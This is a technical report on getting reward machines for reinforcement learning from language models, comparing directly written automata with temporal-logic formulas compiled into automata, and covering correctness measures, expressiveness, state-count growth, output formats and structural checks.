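# Two ways to get a reward machine from a language model: writing the automaton, or writing a temporal logic formula and compiling it

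## The problem, the two routes and what counts as a correct reward machine

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and one way to do this is to write a reward machine. A reward machine is a finite automaton (a small set of states with rules for moving between them) that reads events from the environment and emits a reward on each move. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea.

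Experts have usually built reward machines by hand, but researchers now also ask large language models to produce them from a sentence in ordinary English. The model can write the automaton directly, or it can write a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and a compiler turns that formula into an automaton.

### Why some rewards depend on history

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) gives an example in OfficeWorld, a 12 by 9 grid where one square has a coffee machine, one is the office and some hold decorations. The agent sees only its own position, and it gets a reward of 1 for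 going to the coffee machine and then to the office.

Suppose the agent starts on square (4, 6). It steps left to the coffee machine on (3, 6), goes back to (4, 6), and walks down through (4, 5) to the office on (4, 4). The last step earns a reward of 1. If the agent instead skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4, 6) to (4, 4), the last step is the same move from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but it earns 0. No function of position and action can give both rewards, because the reward depends on whether the agent got coffee earlier.

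A programmer could fix this task by adding a "carrying coffee" flag to the state, but *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan's university slides on reward machines, points out that each new task needs its own changes to the state. A reward machine does the same job in a uniform way. It has its own state, which changes when something relevant happens, and the agent bases its choices on the pair (environment state, machine state). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the reward is Markovian again over these pairs, so ordinary learning algorithms apply unchanged.

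### Propositions, labels and automata

At each step, the machine takes as input a short list of facts rather than the raw environment, which might be a grid position or a camera image. An atomic proposition is a named fact that is true or false at each step, such as "the freezer door is open". The set of propositions true at one step is the label for that step, and the sequence of labels over an episode is a trace. In the coffee walk above, with c for "at the coffee machine" and o for "at the office", the trace is {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}. Three propositions give 2³ = 8 possible labels, and five give 32.

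The labelling function turns what happened at a step into a label. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a function of the state, the action and the next state. In a grid world it can be one line of code. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write it as Python code alongside the machine. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to decide from a picture which propositions hold.

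Labelling functions make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate. In one of Parac and Ardon's tasks, the agent must visit six coloured objects in a prescribed order of colours. When they flipped each proposition with a probability of 2 per cent, a machine that treated every label as correct entered a wrong state in 46 per cent of episodes. A perfectly specified machine can therefore still give the wrong reward. The measures of correctness later in this report assess only the machine and assume that the labels are correct.

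A reward machine in its simple form has five parts:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- an initial state, q₀;
- a set of terminal states, T, at which the episode ends;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and a label and returns the next state;
- a reward function ρ, which takes a state and a label and returns a number.

The following machine rewards an agent for opening a freezer and then closing it. It uses one proposition, f, "the freezer door is open", so there are two labels.

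| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not yet opened (initial) | {} | not yet opened | 0 |
| not yet opened (initial) | {f} | opened | 0 |
| opened | {f} | opened | 0 |
| opened | {} | done (terminal) | 1 |

On the trace {}, {f}, {f}, {} the machine outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. The reward for the label {} is 0 at the start and 1 at the end because the machine has changed state. Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general machine that outputs a reward function at each step instead of a number, but the simple form is enough for everything below.

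Like a reward machine, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has states, an initial state and a transition function, but it has accepting states instead of rewards. It reads a trace from beginning to end and accepts the trace if the last state is accepting. "Deterministic" means that from each state, each label leads to exactly one next state, as in the table, which has one row for every combination of state and label.

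A DFA only accepts or rejects a trace, so it rejects both traces that have failed the task and traces that could still complete it. A reinforcement learning task needs to distinguish the two. Parac, Nodari and colleagues therefore sort traces into three classes. A goal trace has completed the task, a dead-end trace has permanently failed it, and an incomplete trace could still succeed or fail. Their reward machines have an accepting terminal state and a rejecting one. They call a machine valid for a trace if it finishes in the accepting state on a goal trace, in the rejecting state on a dead-end trace, and in neither on an incomplete trace.

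### Temporal logic in plain words

Linear temporal logic, LTL, adds operators about time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). LTL proper concerns traces that go on forever. LTLf is the version for traces that end, which suits reinforcement learning because most training runs in episodes. Four operators do the work:

- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step of the trace.
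- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- X φ, "next": there is a next step, and φ holds there. At the last step of a trace X φ is therefore false, whatever φ is.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

The freezer task becomes F(f ∧ F ¬f), which means that at some step the door is open, and at that step or a later one it is not open. The door cannot be open and not open at once, so it must close at a later step.

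The operators do not correspond exactly to English words. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) translates the instruction "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as G(is_night → at_shelter), "always, if it is night, the agent is at the shelter". The formula has no U, even though the English sentence contains "until". A translation that used U, at_shelter U daylight, would require daylight to arrive before the trace ends, so an episode that stopped at midnight would fail.

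### The example task and the two routes

The running example is the task "Fetch coffee, take it to the office, and never step on a decoration." It has three propositions. At each step, c is true if the agent picks up coffee, o if it is at the office, and d if it steps on a decoration.

On the direct route, the language model receives the task sentence, the list of propositions and a description of the output format, and writes the states and transitions itself. In Parac and Ardon's format, each transition lists a start state, an end state, a condition over the propositions and a reward. A program loads this text as the reward machine.

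On the logic route, the model receives the same sentence and propositions and writes an LTLf formula. A tool such as LTLf2DFA or Spot compiles the formula into a DFA, and a further mechanical step attaches the rewards. Camacho and colleagues proved that the machine built by their version of this procedure gives every history the reward specified by the formula and its reward value. The proof takes the formula as given, so it doesn't rule out errors in the formula.

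### Four measures of correctness

Researchers who test either route need a way to judge whether the model's output is correct. Four measures are either used for this or easily confused with one that is, and the same output can pass one and fail another.

The weakest requirement is that the output is well-formed, meaning that a program can load it. A formula must have matching brackets and use only known operators and the propositions on the list. An automaton has to meet more conditions, most importantly determinism. Suppose a model wrote the freezer machine with two transitions out of the initial state, one to "opened" on the condition f and one back to the initial state on the condition "true". When the door opens, both conditions hold, so the machine has two next states. Parac and Ardon count such non-deterministic machines as malformed. On the logic route the compiler guarantees determinism,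 so well-formedness is a harder test for automata than for formulas, and comparing the two rates of well-formed output is not very informative by itself. A well-formed machine can also have the wrong meaning, for example by rewarding the agent for breaking decorations.

Exact match requires a reference specification, an automaton or formula that an expert wrote beforehand for the same sentence. The output passes if its text is identical to the reference, perhaps after the tester has standardized spacing or state names. Any output that passes agrees with the reference, so the measure's only error is to fail correct answers. For example, the freezer formula F(f ∧ F ¬f) has the same truth value on every trace as F(f ∧ X ¬f), because a door that is open at one step and shut at some later step must at some point be open at one step and shut at the next. Published formulas also vary in this way.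 For a task with two errands "in any order", Camacho and colleagues join two formulas with "and", one for each errand followed by the final step. For coffee and mail, Alechina and Logan join the two possible orders with "or". Either pattern would work for either task, but a model that used a different pattern from the reference would fail.

Trace equivalence removes this problem by comparing behaviour. A reward machine is in effect a function from sequences of labels to rewards, and *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) writes it that way. Two machines are trace-equivalent if they compute the same function. Two DFAs or formulas are trace-equivalent if they give the same verdict on every trace. State names and the way a formula is written therefore don't affect the result. This is the most informative of the four measures, and most of its weaknesses come from how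 testers carry it out.

Parac and Ardon call two reward machines equivalent if both have the same set of minimal accepting label sequences up to length 15. The length limit matters little for small machines. By a textbook result, if two DFAs with m and n states disagree on any trace, they disagree on one shorter than m + n, so 15 steps are enough for automata with a handful of states each. The restriction to accepting sequences matters more, because the test checks which sequences finish the task but not how much reward the machine gives along the way or whether a failed episode ends or continues. The restriction to minimal sequences also matters a lot. A trace that steps on a decoration between the coffee machine and the office contains a step the errand does not need. If the test excludes such traces, it could pass a machine that lacks the ban on decorations.

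Checking a machine is also harder when the model invents its own propositions, as it does in part of Parac and Ardon's work. In their grid of coloured shapes, the reference has five propositions, three for colours and two for shapes, while the model produced six, one for each object. Testers must translate between the two vocabularies before they can compare the machines. Parac and Ardon had the same language model do this by writing each of its propositions as a combination of the reference ones. This is sensible, but a translation error could make a correct machine look wrong or, less probably, a wrong one look correct.

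The last measure is a score from another language model acting as judge. It needs no reference, so it is practical for large numbers of tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 tasks from the XLand-MiniGrid grid-world collection and had open models of several sizes write a reward machine, labelling code and instructions for each. They then used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which had not generated any of the results, to score them.

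It is unclear what a judge's score measures. Creus Castanyer and colleagues head their finding with a claim about "syntactically correct" task structures, which would make the score a measure of form, but then write of "correctness" and "fully correct task specifications", which would include meaning. A judge that reads an automaton can also make the mistakes any reader makes, such as overlooking a missing condition on one transition. It produces no trace on which the machine goes wrong, so nobody can verify its verdict without doing the work again. In this study, the judge and one of the strongest generators, Qwen3-32B, are both Qwen models, so they may well misread a sentence in the same way. A judge's score can reasonably rank generators, and the gaps in that study between large and small models are probably real, but the score should not be compared directly with a trace-equivalence rate,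 because the two measure different things.

### Equivalent to the reference, or what the person meant

At best, three of these measures establish that the model's output agrees with a format, a text or an expert's automaton. The expert had to guess what the person who asked for the coffee wanted, so the expert's automaton may not match that person's intent.

The example sentence doesn't specify whether the ban on decorations continues after the delivery, or whether the agent is rewarded once or each time it returns to the office. Camacho and colleagues, who formalise nearly the same task, added a clause to their formula only to prevent a second reward. A model that left out this clause would have translated the English sentence faithfully, but its output would not match their formula.

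Experts also differ over how to penalise a broken decoration. In the machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the episode ends and the agent receives nothing. Alechina and Logan, in their version with coffee and mail, set the reward at minus infinity. Both machines treat a broken decoration as failure, yet they can teach different behaviour. Suppose the floor is slippery and the agent can choose between a ten-step route with a 10 per cent chance of sliding into a decoration and a safe route of twenty steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces the reward's value by a tenth for each step of delay, the short route is worth about 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.31 under the first scheme and the safe route about 0.12, so the agent takes the risk. Under the second scheme, no risk is acceptable. Whoever said "never step on a decoration" probably meant something closer to the second, though perhaps not an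 infinite penalty.

Some smaller discrepancies don't matter in practice. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a reward for reaching the office only if that square has no decoration, while Alechina and Logan's transition gives one whenever the agent is at the office. No OfficeWorld square has both an office and a decoration, so the difference never affects the reward there. But two machines for the same task that differed in this way would fail a strict equivalence test over every possible sequence of labels.

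A reference machine can include steps that the sentence does not mention. For their robot tasks, Parac and Ardon use machines with additional states for physical preconditions, such as unlocking a drawer before opening it, because those states help to catch labelling errors. If a model translated "Open both the drawer and the window" into a machine with only those two goals, its answer could count as wrong.

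So a reward machine that doesn't match the reference is sometimes still correct, and a match is good evidence only to the extent that the reference's author read the sentence as the user would. This condition is easier to meet in published tests than in practice, because the same researchers usually write both the sentence and the reference, and they have good reason to choose sentences with one clear reading. A user with a vaguer request has no reference and has to judge from the automaton or formula itself whether it matches what they meant.

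## Which tasks each route can state, and at what length

Some tasks have a small automaton but no LTLf formula, while others have a one-line formula whose smallest automaton has thousands of states. A task can therefore rule out one of the routes, however well a language model writes either notation.

### Regular and star-free tasks

We can treat a task as a language, meaning the set of traces that complete it. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the traces in it. A model that writes the automaton directly can therefore express any regular task and no others.

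LTLf covers only some of the regular languages. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* combines older theorems to show that LTLf formulas define exactly the star-free languages. Regular expressions build languages out of single labels with "or", "followed by" and a star for "repeat any number of times". Star-free expressions replace the star with "not", which can still describe some repetition. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) gives an example with two letters, a and b. Traces made up only of b's can be described without a star as those that do not contain an a.

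The repetitions that LTLf does lose are those in groups of two, three or more. Take the task "press the button an even number of times", with one proposition, b, for a press. Two states are enough for a DFA:

| Current state | Label | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| even (initial, accepting) | {} | even |
| even (initial, accepting) | {b} | odd |
| odd | {} | odd |
| odd | {b} | even |

With a reward of 1 on the last row and 0 on the others, this becomes a reward machine that rewards every second press.

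No LTLf formula expresses the task "an even number of presses". The proof uses a result from *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022). If a formula's temporal operators are nested n deep, it has the same truth value on all traces longer than n steps that repeat one fixed label at every step. Roughly, each X moves the point of evaluation one step along, while F and U search among later steps that all have the same label. If a formula of depth n expressed the task, it would have to distinguish a trace of n + 1 steps from one of n + 2 steps, both with a press at every step, because one number is even and the other odd. But the formula has the same truth value on both traces, so it is wrong about one of them.

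Few published reinforcement learning tasks need this kind of counting, though a rule such as "give a bonus on every second delivery" does. "Press the button twice" is star-free, and so is pressing it any other fixed number of times. Sometimes the labelling function can help. If each press toggles a lamp that starts off, a proposition for the lamp turns "press the button an even number of times" into "the lamp is off at the last step", which is an easy formula. A limit on episode length also helps in principle, because a formula can then list all the cases. But for traces of up to 1,000 steps, the result above means that the operators must nest at least 999 deep.

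Two richer notations can express every regular language, including those LTLf cannot. One is the regular expression, which for the button is ((¬b)\*; b; (¬b)\*; b)\*; (¬b)\*, where the semicolon means "followed by". De Giacomo and Vardi point out that regular expressions have no direct way to write "and" or "not", so a ban on decorations would have to go into every part of the expression. Their alternative, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), has both operators. It also has formulas ⟨ρ⟩φ, which mean that some stretch of the trace starting at the current step matches the regular expression ρ and ends where φ holds. Checking whether any trace satisfies an LDLf formula is no harder, in the worst case, than it is for LTLf, and Camacho and colleagues place compiling the two logics into DFAs in the same complexity class. They also find LDLf's syntax less intuitive. A language model has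 presumably seen far fewer LDLf formulas than LTL ones, which would be a practical reason to avoid LDLf.

A smaller extension, described in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026), adds tests to temporal logic for whether the position in the trace is divisible by a given number. The extended logic can express "the trace has an even number of steps". It can't express "an even number of presses" when the agent may press or not at each step, because it can define only regular languages that very shallow circuits can recognise, and by a classical theorem parity is not one of them.

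Neither route can state a task that needs unlimited counting, such as "deliver exactly as many letters as coffees". The agent could be ahead by any number of letters, and each number needs its own state, but an automaton has finitely many states. LTLf and LDLf formulas compile into DFAs, so they have the same limit. Logics with counters can state this kind of task with a formula as short as #a − #b = 0, but no finite reward machine corresponds to it. The task becomes regular if the difference is capped. For example, if the two counts may never differ by more than three, seven states and a failure state are enough.

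### One line of logic, thousands of states

Most practical tasks are star-free, and for these, length matters more than whether each route can state the task. When the task fixes the order of its steps, the two notations are about equally long. For visiting n places in a given order, the formula's length is proportional to n and the automaton has n + 1 states. The coffee task needs four states: before the coffee, carrying it, delivered, and failed.

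When a task's steps can come in any order, the automaton grows much faster than the formula. "Visit n places in any order" is the formula F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, with one proposition for each place. The automaton needs a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of places the agent may already have visited. If two traces have covered different subsets, one includes a place, say the library, that the other doesn't. If the agent then visits every place except the library, only the first trace completes the task, so the two traces must have led to different states. 2ⁿ states are also enough, because each F pᵢ alone is a two-state DFA and the product construction combines them.

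| Places | Symbols in the formula | States in the smallest DFA | Transitions between different states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 17 | 64 | 192 |
| 10 | 29 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

The last column assumes that the agent can be at only one place at a time. If several propositions could be true at once, there would be more transitions.

On the direct route, the language model has to write out 64 states and 192 transitions for six places, and a single wrong target state makes the machine wrong. If the model got each transition right 99 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, all 192 would be right in about 15 per cent of attempts. Real errors are surely not independent, and a later section covers the measured effects of automaton size. On the logic route, the model writes 17 symbols and the compiler produces the 64 states. The learning agent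 faces the same machine either way. In OfficeWorld, which has 108 squares, its learning would have to cover 6,912 pairs of square and machine state.

The gap is smaller if the model can write six two-state automata and have a program combine them, instead of writing one flat automaton. Camacho and colleagues use this construction for tasks with several reward formulas. If the separate DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states, the combined reward machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states.

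### The worst case for compiling, and the way back

The growth from formula to automaton can be much steeper than 2ⁿ. Suppose the agent watches a panel of n lamps, and the task is "finish on a lamp pattern that has appeared before". Write "last" for ¬X true, which holds only at the final step, and ↔ for "exactly when". The formula is

F(X true ∧ (p₁ ↔ F(last ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ F(last ∧ pₙ))).

A temporal logic formula of length proportional to n can state that n lamps have the same on/off pattern at the last step as at some earlier step. Because the last step isn't marked in advance, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) for this task needs a different state for each set of patterns that may have appeared so far. There are 2ⁿ patterns, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of patterns. Three lamps need at least 256 states, four need at least 65,536, and five need more than four billion.

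Compiling an LTLf formula can produce a DFA doubly exponential in the formula's length, which is the worst case Camacho and colleagues give. No better compiler could avoid this, because for some formulas the smallest DFA is that large. They add that the available tools work well in practice. Formulas that require the agent to match whole patterns from its past can cause this growth, but ordinary errands don't require such matching.

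Writing the formula in a logic that looks backwards from the current step saves one exponential in the size of the DFA, according to Sapienza University of Rome's *Linear Time Logic in Finite Trances* (sic). This logic replaces "next" and "until" with operators such as "yesterday" and "since", and it can express the same tasks as LTLf. But the lamp task still needs a DFA with 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, so its backward-looking formula must be exponentially long. The saving helps only with tasks that have short backward-looking formulas, such as "the agent is at the office and has had coffee".

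The bounds for translating an automaton into a formula are also very large. For finite traces, Boker and colleagues credit Thomas Wilke with a translation whose result can be doubly exponential in the size of the DFA. Their own translation, for deterministic automata on infinite traces, can produce a formula of triply exponential length. Neither works for automata that count in groups, as the button automaton does. These figures are upper limits for the known methods and don't prove that any small automaton needs so long a formula. Boker and colleagues show that when only one label is possible, the formula's length need only be proportional to the number of states.

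Still, some tasks are easier to write as states. Suppose an agent operates a lift with three floors by pressing "up" or "down" at each step, and the propositions record only the presses. It starts on the ground floor, must finish there, and must never press "up" at the top or "down" at the bottom. The automaton has one state for each floor and one for failure. A formula exists but takes some thought to find. The first press must be up and the last one down. Any doubles (the same press twice in a row) must alternate between up and down, starting with a double up and ending with a double down. Three identical presses in a row count as two doubles. A language model writing the formula would have to work this out from a sentence that mentions only floors.

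### Tasks that never end

LTL proper covers tasks with no final step, such as patrolling a building. For example, "keep visiting rooms A and B forever" is G F A ∧ G F B. Automata that read infinite traces recognise the ω-regular languages. A common type is the Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it takes one of its accepting transitions infinitely often.

The patrol formula should not go to an LTLf compiler. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace G F φ means only that φ holds at the last step, so the formula would require the robot to end the episode in both rooms at once, which is impossible. A language model that copied the usual LTL pattern would write a well-formed formula that no trace satisfies.

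A reward machine can also run forever and give a reward at each step, but the agent then maximises expected total reward, usually discounted, and this can conflict with patrolling reliably. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that patrols four corner rooms, where a dangling wire blocks the path between A and B. The robot can reach B through D and C and return the same way, or it can try to fix the wire, with a one in five chance of putting itself out of service. If the four sides are equally long, a round is six sides by the safe route and four with the wire fixed. In the time of two safe rounds, a robot that attempts the repair completes three rounds with probability 0.8, or 2.4 on average. A machine that gives a reward for each round therefore favours the repair, and if the repair takes no time, this holds at every discount factor.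 The LTL objective is to maximise the probability of patrolling forever, which is 1 for the safe route and 0.8 for the repair.

Hahn and colleagues combine ω-regular objectives with reward machines by marking some of the machine's transitions as accepting. The agent first maximises the probability of taking these transitions infinitely often, and only then the discounted reward. The ω-regular objective alone is too weak for one of their example tasks, in which a robot must bring mail and coffee in either order but should preferably get the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. The rewards on the transitions can easily express such a preference.

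How the rewards are added up also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) studies agents that maximise the average reward per step over the long run. It proves that for some tasks no reward based only on state, action and next state will do, but that there is always a reward machine whose optimal policies also maximise the probability of completing the task. A machine that gives a fixed reward per round would not work, because it would still favour the repair, which yields 0.8 rounds per four sides, compared with one per six.

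Compilation is also harder for infinite traces. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017), in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, note that deterministic Büchi automata can't express everything in LTL. One task they can't express is F G a ∨ F G b, "from some point on a always holds, or from some point on b always holds". Tools need a more complicated acceptance rule for it, and the automaton can again reach doubly exponential size. Many real specifications are simpler and only combine conditions of the form "nothing bad ever happens" and "something good eventually happens". Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, find that these make up 40 of the 55 patterns in one well-known catalogue and at least 262 of the 959 specifications from a synthesis competition. Such specifications, which don't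 include the endless patrol, compile efficiently into automata that tools can minimise much as they do DFAs.

### Is logic declarative and concise, and a reward machine procedural?

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues for LTL over reward machines on three grounds. LTL is declarative and specifies what should happen, while a reward machine is procedural and specifies how to reward the agent. LTL is more concise and intuitive. It is also more expressive, because reward machines are equivalent to regular expressions and can't specify infinite sequences.

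Temporal logic isn't always more expressive than reward machines. On finite traces, reward machines are more expressive, since they can express the button task and LTLf can't. On infinite traces, LTL can't express "reward every second press" either, so neither notation can express everything the other can. Reward machines can be used for LTL objectives if the agent maximises long-run average reward, a result that Shao also cites.

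Which route is more concise depends on the task. Shao's claim holds for errands in any order but fails for the lift, and the two routes differ little in length for errands in a fixed order.

The distinction between declarative and procedural is more useful, and it matters when someone changes a specification. To add "never step on a decoration" to the six-place task, the model joins G ¬d to the formula with an "and". In the 64-state automaton, the same rule requires a new failure state, a transition into it from each of the 64 states, and "and not d" in the condition of every existing transition. Changes to the rewards are easier in the reward machine, where a bonus of 0.1 for picking up the coffee is one number on one transition. A formula is only true or false, so on the logic route the bonus needs a second formula with its own reward value, and that formula must be true at the pickup but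 not at every step afterwards.

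## Having the model write the automaton

In the direct route, a person prompts the model to write the automaton. A program can then check the reply for many errors that don't depend on what the task means.

### What goes into the prompt

Each proposition needs a definition as well as a symbol. The letter c alone could mean "the agent picks up coffee at this step" or "the agent is carrying coffee". If it means "carrying", c becomes false when the agent puts the cup down, and the machine may need a transition back to an earlier state. To deal with this, Parac and Ardon add a list of physical constraints to the prompt. In their robot scene, an open drawer stays open until something closes it. In their grid of coloured shapes, the propositions for an object hold only while the agent stands on it. The list for the grid also gives the seven labels that can occur, out of the 32 that its five propositions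 allow: the empty label and the six pairs of a colour and a shape.

When nobody has chosen the propositions, the model can write them. Parac and Ardon show the model every task description for an environment at once, so all the tasks share one set of propositions. They tell it not to propose two propositions that negate each other. They also rule out propositions that count things, because the machine's states already record progress.

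The prompt also fixes the output format, and this choice affects which mistakes a program can catch:

- Parac and Ardon's format is an edge list, with lines such as (u0, u1, c & ~d, 0). Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, also write reward machines as edges of this kind. The format is short, but it has no list of states, so a slip such as "u11" for "u1" adds a new state instead of causing an error.
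- Creus Castanyer and colleagues use plain text with four headed parts: the states, the initial state, the transitions and the non-zero rewards. A program can compare the parts with each other, for example to find a transition into a state that the first part doesn't list.
- JSON, a common text format for structured data, can hold the same information in named fields that nearly any programming language can load.
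- A Python function can take a state and a label and return the next state and the reward. It returns only one next state, so it is always deterministic, but the order of its if-statements decides cases that the model may never have considered.

### The coffee task in JSON

For "Fetch coffee, take it to the office, and never step on a decoration", a correct reply could look like this:

```json
{
  "propositions": ["c", "o", "d"],
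  "states": ["u0", "u1", "u2", "u3"],
  "initial": "u0",
  "terminal": ["u2", "u3"],
  "transitions": [
    {"from": "u0", "to": "u1", "guard": "c & !d", "reward": 0},
    {"from": "u0", "to": "u3", "guard": "d",      "reward": 0},
    {"from": "u1", "to": "u2", "guard": "o & !d", "reward": 1},
    {"from": "u1", "to": "u3", "guard": "d",      "reward": 0}
  ]
}
```

The guard is the condition under which the machine takes a transition. If no guard holds, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0, so the file needs only four transitions. Without this convention, the model would have to cover all eight labels in both u0 and u1.

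On the trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, the machine stays in u0, moves to u1, stays there for two steps, and moves to u2 with a reward of 1. On {c}, {d}, it moves to u1 and then to the dead state u3, where the episode ends with no reward. The English sentence doesn't specify whether the ban on decorations continues after delivery. In the machine, the ban ends on delivery because u2 is in the list of terminal states.

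The reward machine takes at most one transition per step. If the coffee machine were inside the office, the label {c, o} would move the reward machine only from u0 to u1, and the agent would need a later step in the office to get the reward. A formula such as F(c ∧ F o) is true at the step where both hold, because F includes the current step. The two specifications therefore differ on such traces, but they agree when the coffee and the office are on different squares.

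Each forward guard includes "and not d". A model translating the sentence phrase by phrase could easily write just c as the guard for "fetch coffee" and d for "step on a decoration". The following table lists the transitions out of u0 that would then apply.

| Label at u0 | With guards c and d | With guards c & !d and d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {} or {o} | stay in u0 | stay in u0 |
| {c} or {c, o} | to u1 | to u1 |
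| {d} or {d, o} | to u3 | to u3 |
| {c, d} or {c, d, o} | to u1 and to u3 | to u3 |

In the last row, the machine with bare guards is non-deterministic. The bare guards o and d cause the same problem in u1. A strict program rejects such a file, while a lenient one takes the first transition that matches, so the meaning depends on the order of the lines. The machine behaves correctly if the line for d comes first, but if the line for c comes first, an agent that picks up coffee while standing on a decoration goes on to u1 and can still earn the reward.

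This can matter even in a grid where no square has both coffee and a decoration, because a labelling function that makes mistakes can still output {c, d}.

### Checks that need no knowledge of the task

Once the reply is parsed, a program can test several things:

- Every state and proposition in a transition appears in the declarations, and every reward belongs to a transition that exists.
- From each state, no label satisfies the guards of two transitions.
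- From each state, every label leads somewhere.
- Some path leads from the initial state to every other state. Unless the task repeats forever, some path also leads from every state to a terminal one.
- No loop of transitions has a positive total reward, unless the task is meant to repeat.

Testing for determinism is simple with few propositions, because the program can try every label in every state. The coffee machine needs 16 trials. With 20 propositions, each state has over a million labels, so it is better to use a satisfiability solver (a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true) to check whether any two guards can hold together.

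The test can also take physical constraints into account. In the grid of coloured shapes, the bare guards "red" and "green" never hold together, since no object has two colours. A program that checks only the seven possible labels would accept them, while one that checks all 32 combinations would not. The stricter test is safer when the labels come from a model that can make mistakes.

Determinism is harder to check in the format of Creus Castanyer and colleagues. Their transitions carry named events instead of formulas, and each event is a separate Python function. A combined condition such as "on the purple door and not holding a key" needs its own event. A program can't determine from the machine's text alone whether two events can happen together. Their machine for the Meta-World robot tasks has two transitions out of the initial state, one for being near the object and one for grasping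 it. A gripper that holds an object is presumably also near it, so both events would be true, and the next state would depend on how the code orders them.

Missing transitions are the least satisfactory item on the list. Both formats let the model omit transitions that change nothing or cover them with a line marked "else". This saves a lot of text, but every label then leads somewhere by default, so a test for missing transitions can't fail. If the model forgot the line from u1 to u3, the file would still load, and the agent could walk over decorations once it had the coffee.

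A stricter prompt could require the model to write out the cases where the machine stays in the same state. In u1 the guard for staying would be !o & !d, and a program could check that the three guards cover all eight labels. This would catch a line the model dropped by accident. It wouldn't catch the error if the model left out decorations altogether, because the guards would then be o and !o, which also cover all eight labels.

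A related clue is a proposition that the prompt lists but no guard uses, which probably means something is wrong. The clue is weaker when several tasks share a list, since one task may not need every proposition. Over all their tasks, Parac and Ardon found that all but one of 173 generated propositions appeared in at least one machine.

These tests find errors in published machines. Creus Castanyer and colleagues print a machine for a Minecraft-like game in which the agent collects wood, stone, iron and a diamond. It declares four states, u0 to u3, but its last transition leads to u4. Three of its four rewards are for transitions that don't exist, such as getting stone in u0, where the only event that matters is getting wood. As printed, the machine rewards only getting wood. The agent learned the whole sequence in their experiment, so they probably ran a different version or looked up rewards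 by event alone.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues prove that a reward machine leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged if it has no loop that gains reward and its final reward is large enough. They state that all their machines meet the condition on loops, but the Meta-World machine, as printed, does not. Approaching the object earns 0.2, grasping it earns 0.4, and letting go costs 0.4 and returns the machine to its initial state, so an agent gains 0.2 each time it repeats the sequence.

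All of these tests would still pass a machine that sends the agent to the office first and to the coffee machine afterwards.

### Breaking the job into parts

A model can write the whole machine in one reply, but several systems divide the work. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) used three prompts with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They first told the model that it was an expert in American traffic rules and asked for the steps to turn right at an intersection. The model's answer, in ordinary prose, was to get into the right lane, signal, and check for traffic and pedestrians. They then asked it to match each step to a fixed list of propositions and actions, and finally to give the states and transitions. In the resulting automaton, the agent may proceed when it is at the intersection, the light is green,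 and no car or pedestrian is in the way.

One published procedure adds one state for each instruction and makes the last state accepting. This works well for a recipe with a fixed order, but it has no obvious way to represent alternatives. For more complicated automata, the same researchers show the model a few example DFAs with descriptions and ask for a complete DFA. The examples needn't be about the same subject as the new task.

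Alinejad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LANTERN*, put everything into one prompt with five instructions. The model must:

1. pick out the sub-goals and the order in which they depend on each other;
2. define states that stand for milestones;
3. write a deterministic transition function;
4. name the initial and accepting states;
5. describe each state in words.

Their example task is to collect a key and a shield, then open a chest for a sword, then defeat a dragon. The model's automaton is a chain of five states with the transitions key, shield, sword and dragon. But the task doesn't require the agent to collect the key before the shield, so a correct automaton needs a sixth state for an agent that has the shield but not the key. In the model's automaton, an agent that picks up the shield first makes no progress, and if it can pick up the shield only once, it can never finish. The chain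 is deterministic and every state is reachable, so none of the structural tests would reveal the problem.

For tasks with independent sub-goals, Parac and Ardon prompt the model to write a separate small machine for each sub-goal, and a program combines the machines with the product construction. Two sub-goals are independent if neither has to come before the other and neither's propositions restrict the other.

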